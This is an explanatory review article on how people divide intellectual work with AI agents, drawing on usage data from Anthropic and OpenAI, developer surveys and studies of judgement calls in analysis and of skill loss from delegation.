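# Dividing work between people and AI agents: human judgement, delegated execution and the record of both

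## Judgement, execution and the ways of working with an agent

Dividing work with an AI agent means choosing which parts of an intellectual task the agent carries out and which parts a person keeps. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read files, run code and take many steps towards a goal on one instruction. Programmers took up agents early, and people in research, finance, law and management now use them too. Commonly, the agent does the labour of a project, while the person makes the judgements and stays accountable for the outcome, whoever or whatever did the work. But many steps that look like labour contain a choice, and an agent working through them quickly makes those choices along the way.

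### What happens in a session

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model combined with a harness, a program that runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it.

A session begins with a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to the company's agent Claude Code, gives the example of a developer who asks for a "like" button on a web page. The agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result. The developer tries the button, perhaps finds it too small, and writes another prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's part into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though these phases blend together in practice.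 The agent stops when it assesses that it has finished or needs more information. It therefore decides first whether the work is done, and the person can only overrule that decision afterwards.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, and the agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn. Most of the steps in a session therefore happen between prompts, without a person directing each one.

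### Telling judgement from execution

Judgement means deciding what to aim at, which defensible option to take, what the evidence means and what counts as good enough. Execution means carrying out what someone has decided, for example by writing code, running experiments, calculating or formatting.

The proposal to split work between people and computers along this line is much older than language models. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) described a log of his own working hours from the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant how to plot them. He proposed that people should set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. He expected this partnership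 to last perhaps 10 years, or perhaps 500, before machines outdid people at most kinds of thinking.

Licklider's log of his own work is weak evidence, as he admitted, but one entry bears directly on the line between judgement and execution. He needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had used the same measure of the speech-to-noise ratio. He spent several hours converting the data to a common measure, then a few seconds reading off the answer. He counted those hours as clerical work, but someone had to choose the common measure, and a different choice might have changed the comparison.

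The same thing happens in almost any data analysis. In a small project, for example, an analyst might have ten years of trading records for one investment fund and want to know whether trading in it has grown.

| Step | Kind of step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that growth in trading is worth knowing about | Judgement | Nothing in the records settles what the analyst should care about |
| Loading the files and joining the years | Execution | Row counts and totals show whether it worked |
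| Dropping days with extreme values | Looks like execution, hides a choice | An extreme day may be a recording error or a real market panic |
| Measuring volume in shares or in dollars | Looks like execution, hides a choice | Both are standard, and they diverge when the price moves |
| Fitting the trend to raw values or to logarithms | Looks like execution, hides a choice | One assumes growth by a steady amount, the other by a steady percentage |
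| Calculating the slope and drawing the chart | Execution | A second program can reproduce the number |
| Saying what the trend means and whether it is solid enough to publish | Judgement | The answer depends on who will rely on it and for what |

The three steps that hide a choice are judgement calls, which are decisions between defensible options with no correct answer to check against. Each takes up a line or two of code. An agent told to clean the data and estimate the trend will write those lines without stopping, and an analyst who accepts the result has deferred to the agent's preferred option, whether or not they noticed.

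In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran an experiment very close to this project. They gave 150 agents the same records for a large American fund, covering 2015 to 2024, and had each one independently test six hypotheses about the market. The middle half of the agents' estimates of growth in trading volume spanned 10.69 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares accounted for 95% of the variance. Among agents that chose the same unit, the spread shrank to a quarter of a point or less, so they barely differed in how they carried out the calculation. For the gap between quoted buying and selling prices, the choice between raw values and logarithms explained 88% of the variance. No single choice explained most of the disagreement on market efficiency, where the most influential one accounted for only 17%.

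Dropping outliers can matter just as much. Gao and Xiao also used agents to re-examine ten published studies by running the defensible alternatives to each study's methods. In one finance paper, a rule for cleaning the sample was among the decisive choices. Of the valid alternatives, 95% kept the direction of the published result, but only 17% also remained statistically significant. An agent rated which alternatives were valid, so these percentages are a reason to doubt the result but don't establish that it is wrong. Across the ten studies, the choices most able to overturn a conclusion were mostly not mentioned in the published text.

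Small choices can also accumulate in one direction. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents identical survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, but also gave each one a short statement of belief for or against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and selected one to report. The two groups produced nearly identical estimates in the first round, then diverged. When early models showed immigration slightly reducing support for welfare, an agent given the anti-immigration belief treated that as a consistent finding, while one given the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Both are reasonable next steps, and in 31 of 40 analyses that Miao and colleagues drew from this and three similar topics, at least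 two of three statistically trained reviewers found no major error.

Few users give an agent a political belief, and the size of that effect may not carry over to ordinary work. But Gao and Xiao traced much of the disagreement among their own agents to each model family's stable preference for particular measures. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) links similar disagreement to the number of control variables, the regression method, the calculation of standard errors and the pooling of years, all of which a busy person might treat as technical details.

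The line between "what to do" and "how to do it" is only a rough guide. Anthropic used a version of it to classify decisions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A better test for a given step is whether a competent colleague might have done it differently, and whether that would have changed the answer. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether a colleague might have chosen differently, but an agent can help check whether the answer changes by running both versions.

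### Support, human-in-the-loop and delegation

People can work with an agent in several ways, and the usual terms for these overlap. Support means using the agent for parts of a task, or to question and inform, while the person keeps working through the problem. Delegation means handing over a whole task and receiving a result without working through the problem oneself. Delegation saves working time, but checking whether the result is right takes time and skill.

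In human-in-the-loop work, the work cannot go past certain points until a person has decided. A decision gate is a fixed point in the workflow where a named person must decide before the agent continues. Gates can be used with either way of working. The analyst with the fund records could delegate the entire analysis and still put a gate before the choice of measure or before publication.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows how much the way of working with an agent can change while the technology stays the same. It describes five roles for a user who asks the same agent, with the same model and tools, to help them understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

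As an operator, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for search queries, summaries and code completions. As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan and might give the agent the reading while keeping the hypotheses and data analysis. A consultant comments on a plan the agent drew up and leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle or needs a sign-off. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy, the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, is a choice separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can stop and ask before every action.

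In their example of an approver, the agent selects the datasets itself, contacts the user when an analysis tool requires an access key, and asks for confirmation that the report should be a casual document in bullet points. This user is in the loop by any formal definition, but approves only the report's format, not the choice of data on which its conclusions rest.

### From one scale to four dimensions

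The idea of grading such arrangements comes from engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator controls the arms and sensors of a remote underwater vehicle, and set out ten levels of automation. At the first level, the computer offers no help. Over the next few, it suggests options, narrows them down and recommends one. At the middle levels, it acts once the person approves, or acts unless the person vetoes in time. At the tenth, it decides everything and acts without regard to the person. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety website, argues that the long debate about whether pilots and air traffic controllers should stay in the loop is really about which level to use.

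Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They separated four functions, each of which a system can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The fund analyst might automate the first and last almost completely but still do most of the selecting. Graded levels are still in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' own agents by risk, cites both works as predecessors and adopts the five roles of Feng and colleagues.

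Shneiderman (2020) proposed that designers treat automation and human control as two separate dimensions and aim for high levels of both. He rejected the trade-off implied by a single scale, on which more automation means less human control.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, provide survey evidence that people's wishes do not fit a single scale either. They asked 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 scenarios in nine domains of life and work, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. Each respondent rated one randomly selected scenario per domain, giving 2,601 ratings. On a scale from 0 (the AI does none of the task) to 4 (it does all of it), the average preference ranged from 1.51 for mental health to 2.40 for travel, and was 1.96 for workplace tasks. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of ratings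 and none of it in 16%.

Respondents who saw more need for collaboration did not want less automation, which suggests that the two are not opposite ends of one scale. With trust, domain and other factors held constant, each extra point on the five-point collaboration rating was associated with a 0.012-point increase in desired automation (95% confidence interval −0.028 to 0.051). Learning tasks, for example, had the third-highest preference for automation and one of the higher ratings for collaboration.

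Wheeler and colleagues describe delegation along four dimensions. Execution is how much of the task the AI performs, collaboration is how far the person stays involved, and leadership is how much the AI directs the activity. Authority is whether consequential actions remain subject to a person's approval, review or override. The dimensions are separable but related. Respondents who wanted the AI to lead more also tended to want it to do more of the task, by 0.2 points for each point of leadership.

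The evidence on authority is the weakest of the four because the survey had no rating for it. It comes from written answers about how the AI should do the task. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% asked for assistance or joint work, 48.0% asked the AI to perform the task itself, and 25.6% asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved review, approval or a final say for themselves. Others may have assumed they would have the last word, but the survey cannot show that. The collaboration question also asked how much collaboration the task needed, which is slightly different from how much the respondent wanted. All of these are preferences about imagined agents, so they do not show which arrangement produces good work.

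The analyst with the fund records can set each of the four dimensions separately. The agent could write all the code and propose the plan, the analyst could talk through each stage with it, and the choice between dollars and shares could still wait for the analyst's approval. That approval means little unless the analyst knows that there was a choice, what the other option would have given, and the rationale (the reasons for the decision, including the alternatives rejected and why). Good decisions also depend partly on tacit knowledge, which a practitioner uses but has not put into words. The agent will not have this knowledge unless someone supplies it. Anyone dividing a piece of work with an agent therefore has to settle at which points a person must decide and what that person must know to decide well.

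## How engineers and researchers divide the work now

Most people who work with agents already set the goal and accept or reject the result themselves, and leave most of the choices in between to the agent. The evidence comes from Anthropic's data on Claude Code sessions, a study of software developers by Ververs and colleagues, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's own researchers use agents. Each measures something different, and none measures how much a given decision changed the result.

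### Who decides in a Claude Code session

The 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts, and no researcher at Anthropic read individual ones. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labelled each decision as planning or execution, and as made by the user or the agent. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done. Execution decisions concerned which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use or which commands to run. People's average shares, about 70% of planning and 20% of execution, come from these labels.

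The agent made about 30% of the planning decisions, including what counts as done. It also took more actions between prompts when it made more of the planning decisions. It took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

The model also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they framed their instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. The rating is specific to the task, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and can spot the case it mishandles. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led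 to about 12 actions and 3,200 words.

An agent may therefore take a long run of actions because an expert gave it an instruction precise enough to keep it usefully busy, or because a user left it to plan the work itself. The number of actions per prompt does not distinguish between these cases.

Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. The rates below are adjusted for kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and whether the user worked in software.

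| User's rated expertise | Verified success | At least partial success | Verified success after hitting trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% | 4% |
| Intermediate to expert | 28–33% | 91–92% | 15% (experts only) |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject was enough to get most of it. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing, novices abandoned it without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%.

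These results fit the idea that the person contributes judgement about the problem and the agent contributes the technical work. But the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user whose agent keeps failing may seem less sure of the subject, so part of the link could come from the outcome affecting the expertise rating. The definition of success also has a gap. An agent might measure trading volume in dollars without mentioning that it could use shares instead. If the code runs and the analyst thanks the agent, the session can count as a verified success even though the analyst never knew there was a choice.

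Anthropic checked some of the model's labels against automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports the model's labels for the kind of work in a session, but the logs cannot show who made a decision. The company also found that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, though both models could make the same mistake. It could not observe whether anyone used the code afterwards.

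The sample also leaves out a substantial share of Claude Code use. Anthropic excluded sessions run through other companies' code editors and through software development kits, as well as "headless" runs, in which a user gives a single prompt from the command line. Much of this use is automated pipelines, where nobody converses with the agent. People probably make fewer of the decisions in such runs, so the 70% figure for conversations may be too high for agent use as a whole.

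Most of the sessions were also about software, so the averages may not hold for an analyst or a lawyer. Writing, fixing and testing code made up 56% of sessions. Only 13% produced analysis or prose, although that share roughly doubled over the seven months, to about 20%.

### What four early adopters kept for themselves

Ververs and colleagues looked for the reasons people keep some decisions and hand over others in what four experienced programmers published about their work with agents in 2025. Armin Ronacher was building production infrastructure, Peter Steinberger ran several agents in parallel, Mitchell Hashimoto published every agent session behind one feature of a program, and Simon Willison wrote about agent methods in general. The researchers labelled each paragraph by its main action or responsibility, then grouped the labels into three parts of the human role.

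They call one part intent formation, which means deciding the software's purpose, the constraints it must meet and what would count as success. All four programmers did this themselves, though they used agents to draft specifications and suggest alternatives. Ronacher designed the system and its database before letting an agent write anything, and used the agent to talk through his ideas and find mistakes. Steinberger often began with a deliberately vague request and worked out what he wanted by watching the agent build it.

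Design operationalization means turning that intent into something an agent can act on. It includes choosing what information the agent sees, writing the prompts, setting up the environment where it runs, and breaking the project into tasks. Hashimoto, for example, asked the agent for his feature in pieces, partly because he found smaller pieces easier to review and understand. The programmers delegated little of this work to agents beyond carrying out setup decisions they had already made.

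Evaluation covers judging the output and deciding what to do about it. Agents ran tests and helped to review code, but the programmers set the standard. Ronacher asked an agent for a rate limiter, a component that restricts how often users can call a service. The result worked, but the agent had made poor decisions about storage and left out jitter, the small random variation that stops many users from retrying at the same moment. He thought someone who knows rate limiters could easily fix this, but that it was dangerous for anyone else. Hashimoto threw away working code because he could see the approach was wrong.

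Ververs and colleagues summarise the division with a responsibility matrix, a tool from project management known as RACI. It separates four relations to a task:

| Relation | Meaning | How the four programmers applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Does the work | The person for most kinds of task, the agent for a few, both for others such as research |
| Accountable | Answers for the outcome | Always the person |
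| Consulted | Gives advice or information | The agent, especially about unfamiliar code |
| Informed | Receives what it needs to know | The agent, through the context that the person supplies |

The matrix is useful because it separates doing a task from answering for it. The agent may write most of the code without being accountable for any of it. The "responsible" row counts kinds of task rather than hours, so the agent could also be doing more of the total work.

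But the four meant different things by accountability. Ronacher reviewed every line. Hashimoto insisted on a thorough manual review before release, and Willison required proof that the code worked. Steinberger said he no longer read most of the code and relied on knowing the system's structure. An employer who asked only whether they accepted accountability would get the same answer from all four and learn little about how likely each was to catch a mistake like the one in the rate limiter.

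### What developers thought in 2026

Four prominent programmers may not be typical of developers, and agents have improved since those four wrote. Ververs and colleagues therefore surveyed developers between August 4 and September 15, 2026. Of the 413 people who answered at least one question, they excluded 132 who had skipped too many of the central questions, 33 who gave the same answer for every task, and 6 who failed an attention check. Among the 242 who remained, 171 used coding agents at least monthly, 69 did not, and two gave too little information to classify.

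Respondents rated who should do each of 19 tasks, from 1 for the human alone to 5 for the agent alone. These are some of the answers from agent users:

| Task | Average | Mainly or only the human | About equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 1.71 | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 1.88 | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that a change works | 2.12 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
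| Judging which information matters for a task | 2.75 | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 3.01 | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into chunks a person can review | 3.21 | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Writing an implementation and checking it with tests | 3.72 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4.17 | 4% | 12% | 84% |

The researchers had used the 2025 writings to predict the survey answers for 15 of the tasks. Eleven predictions held, two were inconclusive and two failed. The two that failed were about judging which information matters and splitting work into reviewable chunks. The early adopters had kept both tasks for themselves, but the survey placed them in the shared range. Ververs and colleagues attribute the changes to agents getting better at handling context and planning.

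"Shared" describes an average here, and developers seem to disagree about who should do these tasks more than they agree to do them jointly. Only 26% of agent users thought that the human and the agent should judge the relevance of information about equally. Nearly half gave that task mainly or wholly to the human, and 28% gave it to the agent. Opinion is similarly divided on reviewing a change, where the average is almost exactly in the middle but equal numbers of people lean each way.

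When an agent selects the documents and test results that matter or divides the work for review, it also affects how well a person can do their own part. It can leave out a document or result that would have changed the plan, and it influences which changes the reviewer sees together. A developer who makes the final decision to ship can therefore still depend on the agent for the information behind that decision.

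Respondents disagreed much less about accountability. Among agent users, 90% agreed that a developer should be as accountable for an agent's defective code as for code they wrote themselves, and 2% disagreed. Among non-users, 94% agreed. Yet 36% of agent users said that for many tasks they trusted their AI tools more than themselves (47% disagreed). A developer who holds both views may be inclined to accept the agent's answer when it conflicts with their own, so their approval adds less protection than one would expect from the accountability figures.

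People who used agents more also trusted them more, and the survey's rough indices of use and trust correlated at 0.58. Ververs and colleagues attribute this mostly to experience. But each person answered the survey only once, so people who trusted agents from the start may also have used them more. Non-users ranked the tasks in much the same order as users but gave far less to the agent. They rated writing and testing an implementation at 2.41, compared with 3.72 for users.

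The survey collected opinions about who should do each task, so it does not show who does them now. The apparent change since 2025 comes from comparing four well-known programmers with 171 different people, and may partly reflect who was surveyed. The respondents do not represent all developers. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. German and other respondents gave similar answers, which makes a large national bias unlikely, but people who choose to answer a survey about coding agents may differ from those who ignore it. The broad order of the tasks is more reliable than the percentages.

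### Three notions of collaboration

Developers also differ in how they want to work with agents. Ververs and colleagues described two styles: a clean division of labour with results the person can inspect, and close collaboration that takes continuous attention but leaves the person with a good grasp of the result. About a third of agent users preferred to collaborate on a familiar task with an easily checked result, but 78% preferred to do so on an unfamiliar task where mistakes would be hard to see.

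The researchers then analysed 154 written answers about how people would like to work with an agent, and found three notions of collaboration. Most respondents thought of collaboration in terms of individual steps. They would collaborate when the code was unfamiliar or they expected the agent to be unreliable, and hand over work that had clear requirements and a result they could test. The most common way of collaborating was to question the agent until they understood what it had built or proposed.

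Only 14 respondents gave a personal preference without an engineering reason, and their preferences conflicted. One had been programming for almost 30 years and never wanted to write another line of code. Another saw software as a craft and quickly got bored reviewing an agent's work. An efficient division of labour could suit the first person but make the second worse at reviewing, since a bored reviewer may approve things without much thought.

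Other respondents used "collaboration" to mean the way the whole project was organised. One described five phases, from setup to documentation, and counted writing guidelines for the agent as collaboration, although the researchers had classed this as preparation for handing work over. Two colleagues could therefore agree to "collaborate with the agent" but mean quite different ways of working. Ververs and colleagues expect such differences to cause friction within teams.

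Their own analysis was divided between a researcher and an agent. Prechelt read about a third of the answers by hand and defined the main categories before bringing in Claude Opus 5. In each of eight rounds, the agent prepared a document of about 300 to 700 lines with observations and proposed changes, and he spent one to three hours accepting, rejecting or rewriting them. The agent then applied the categories to individual answers, and he did not check each one. The process was exhausting but several times faster than manual work.

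The agent sometimes marked too much text or applied a category too readily. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to find out which views existed, and a few wrong labels would not remove a view from the results. They did not consider the labels accurate enough to measure how common each view was. How much checking was enough depended on what the researchers meant to claim, which only they could decide.

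### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

Prechelt worked with one agent at a time, but some of OpenAI's researchers run four or more at once. In mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents' total running time was less than its staff's total working time.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, agents run for 24.8 hours for every eight-hour human day, added up across agents that often run at the same time. This total includes time spent on work that is later thrown away. If an agent spends four hours on an approach that the researcher then discards, it still adds half an agent-workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, therefore reads too much into the figure by describing it as more than three days of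 "research output" for each day that a researcher works.

Use of agents was also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, while someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, so an average ratio of 3.1 probably describes few individual researchers. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

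OpenAI sorted the agents' output tokens, the small units of text a model produces, by type of work. It used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of experiments. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

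Researchers used to get some of their technical help from colleagues. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments noticed falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. Fewer people also asked for help in one of the main internal support channels. Agents seem to have taken over this work from colleagues, while the researchers who needed the help stayed in charge of the experiments.

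Over the latest six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human an estimated four to eight hours. Kahn mistakenly reported these hours as the time the agents took. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the company's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help.

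A count of interventions does not show what people contributed, because supplying a missing password and telling the agent that it is testing the wrong hypothesis would each count as one. The figure also relies on a model to classify the sessions, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. The excluded tasks may well include much of the work that depends most on judgement, because it is hard to tell whether an exploratory analysis has succeeded.

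OpenAI says its staff still choose the direction of the research, decide which findings to follow up, and have the final say on expanding, halting or releasing a system. The token counts cannot confirm this account. OpenAI's researchers have unusual access to computing power and build the agents they use, so other workplaces may divide the work differently.

### Where the evidence agrees, and what counting misses

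In all three bodies of evidence, people choose the goals and agents produce most of the technical work. This pattern is fairly convincing because the evidence comes from different methods and different groups. None of it suggests that people keep all of the judgement, however. The agents in Anthropic's data made almost a third of the planning decisions, and many of the developers surveyed by Ververs and colleagues would let an agent judge which information matters.

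OpenAI's finding that planning is a minimal part of agents' output is consistent with this, because the two companies calculated different things. Anthropic calculated the agent's share of all planning decisions, while OpenAI calculated planning's share of all the text that agents produced. Suppose an agent writes 9,600 words in a session and makes three of the session's ten planning decisions, using 30 words for each. It has made 30% of the planning decisions in less than 1% of its output. An agent can therefore do much of the planning even when planning is a low share of its tokens. That share also doesn't measure how much planning people did, because their words are not in the total.

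Counting decisions comes closer to what someone dividing the work wants to know, but the result depends on how the counter classifies them. Anthropic's classifier treated the choice of programming language as execution. Steinberger, one of the programmers studied by Ververs and colleagues, included languages and dependencies (outside software a program relies on) among the important decisions he still had to make. A classifier that followed his view could divide the same sessions differently between planning and execution.

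A count also gives every decision the same weight. Suppose the analyst with the fund records chooses the fund, the years, the question, the length of the report and the style of the chart, and the agent decides to measure volume in dollars. The analyst has made five of the six decisions. But in Gao and Xiao's experiment, the choice between dollars and shares explained most of the disagreement. If the agent never mentions that choice, a classifier reading the transcript might not list it.

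Counting actions or tokens can also understate a person's role in a session. A researcher who reads an agent's early results and abandons the project may write only one sentence, while the agent has taken hundreds of actions and produced thousands of words. That sentence is a tiny share of the session by either count, but the decision it records determines what becomes of all the agent's work.

To find out whose decisions mattered, researchers would need to change individual decisions and measure how much the result changes. Gao and Xiao could do this for statistical choices because an agent can rerun an analysis with little effort. The decisions that people most often keep, such as which question to pursue, are much harder to test this way because a different question leads to a different project, and there is no common result to compare.

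## Whether the agent should support the thinking or do it

The main argument for using an agent as support, rather than handing it whole tasks, is that people may get worse at the decisions they still want to make themselves once they stop doing the work that leads up to them.

### The argument for support

*The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay by an astrophysicist, makes the case with two imaginary PhD students. Alice and Bob each spend a year on a project that their supervisor could finish in a month or two, and each publishes a sound paper. Alice reads the papers herself and debugs her own code. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write up the results. Their supervisor sees the same progress from both, but only Alice can work through an unfamiliar paper or look at a plot and sense that something is wrong.

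The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. Intellectual work produces understanding in the worker as well as a result.
2. Much of that understanding comes from doing the work.
3. The worker's later judgements depend on that understanding.
4. The aim often becomes clear only during the work, so nobody can fully specify it beforehand.

It follows that people who delegate the whole of their work weaken the judgement they meant to keep.

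Fourie, in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, puts much of this into an economic model of academic writing. Drafting a paper produces a manuscript of quality Q and also changes J, the judgement that the author brings to the next one. Judgement fades at a rate δ unless practice replaces it:

J next year = (1 − δ) × J now + learning

The learning comes from putting a problem into one's own words, revising, checking claims against sources and getting feedback. The total value of the work is Q + ωJ, where J is next year's judgement and ω is the weight someone gives it. An editor assessing a single submission might set ω close to zero, but a university teaching first-year students should not. Two people can therefore agree about all of an agent's effects on a student and the student's paper, yet disagree about whether the student should use one.

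Fourie's four sources of learning are a modelling choice, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. The model is useful mainly for showing that researchers need to establish how much learning a given kind of delegation removes.

### A better result with less understanding

One objection is that an agent may do the work better than the person would have. If the result is what matters, the person's understanding is only a by-product.

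*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) measured both. In the study, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Each student was randomly assigned either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that explained syntax and gave generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so that they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students were not told that questions about their code would follow.

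The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about what their own code contained and how it behaved. Finally, every student had 20 minutes to add features using only the chatbot. The agent users started this task from better code but did only slightly better at it. Their advantage reversed when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how accurate each student's first version had been. This adjusted comparison is less reliable than the others because the tool had affected the accuracy of the first version.

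The agent also hid differences in skill. Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming at the start built better websites. With the agent, novices built websites as accurate as the experts' but understood them less well. Like Alice and Bob's supervisor, a teacher or employer who saw only the finished websites would have trouble telling which students understood their work.

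An agent can improve the result, and sometimes the result is nearly all that matters. *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* concedes that a cure for Alzheimer's disease would be invaluable whether a human or an AI discovered it. But when someone will have to explain, correct or extend the result later, understanding it is part of the work's purpose.

### What doing the work teaches

People tend to remember what they produce better than what they read. Fourie cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found an advantage of about 0.40 standard deviations. But most of the studies tested memory for simple verbal material, and the advantage shrank as the material became more complex.

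Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial closer to ordinary work in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

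Programmers with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it (p = 0.01), a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. They were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished the second task and four of the 26 programmers without AI did not. The difference in scores was widest on questions about debugging. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with the assistant. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio worked, so fixing them meant learning the ideas that the quiz tested.

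Results within the AI group varied a great deal with how people used the assistant:

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check the code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
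| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the table can't show that the approach caused the score. The programmers who kept asking for help with debugging may already have been struggling. Still, the two people with the highest average also let the assistant write their code. They differed from the full delegators mainly in asking about it afterwards.

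Shen and Tamkin's study supports the common objection that some execution teaches nothing. Programmers who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but their quiz scores were not notably different. In a pilot, people without AI lost time to Python string formatting and other details unrelated to Trio, so the main trial included hints about those details.

*The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* replies that nobody can separate the boring parts from the important ones in advance, because it may take years to recognise which afternoon of debugging taught something. That claim is too strong. An experienced programmer could say beforehand that a beginner should struggle with a misunderstanding of how Trio schedules its tasks, but not with a misspelt variable name. The beginner often can't tell, though, and is usually the one who decides what to hand over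 to an agent.

People can also learn from work they did not do. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people practised cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They put in less effort during practice, but later wrote better letters without help than people who had received feedback from human editors. Complete beginners also often learn more from worked examples than from unguided attempts.

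Understanding comes from thinking about the material. Doing the work is a common way to make oneself think about it, but not the only one. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) and *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) both distinguish uses of AI that replace the thinking a skill requires from uses that leave that thinking to the person.

### Learning a skill and keeping one

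Shen and Tamkin studied people learning something new. People who already have a skill face a different risk, that it will fade. *Is AI making us stupid?*, a 2026 review by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, considers both risks and separates them from a third, the loss of basic cognitive abilities. These abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, underlie all the skills people acquire through practice, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft.

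In their review, Cash and colleagues expect that people who hand a skill entirely to AI will not learn it or will gradually lose it. They think basic abilities are safer, because decades of research on brain training show that people improve at the trained task but hardly at all in general. This evidence is indirect, since an ability that training can't raise might still decline with disuse. Cash and colleagues leave open what happens over decades, or to people who rely on AI from early childhood.

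The evidence is strongest on learning. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school mathematics students either an ordinary chatbot, a tutor that withheld answers and offered guided help, or no AI. According to Fourie, the chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower than the no-AI group on a later test where nobody could use AI. The tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well as the no-AI group on the later test.

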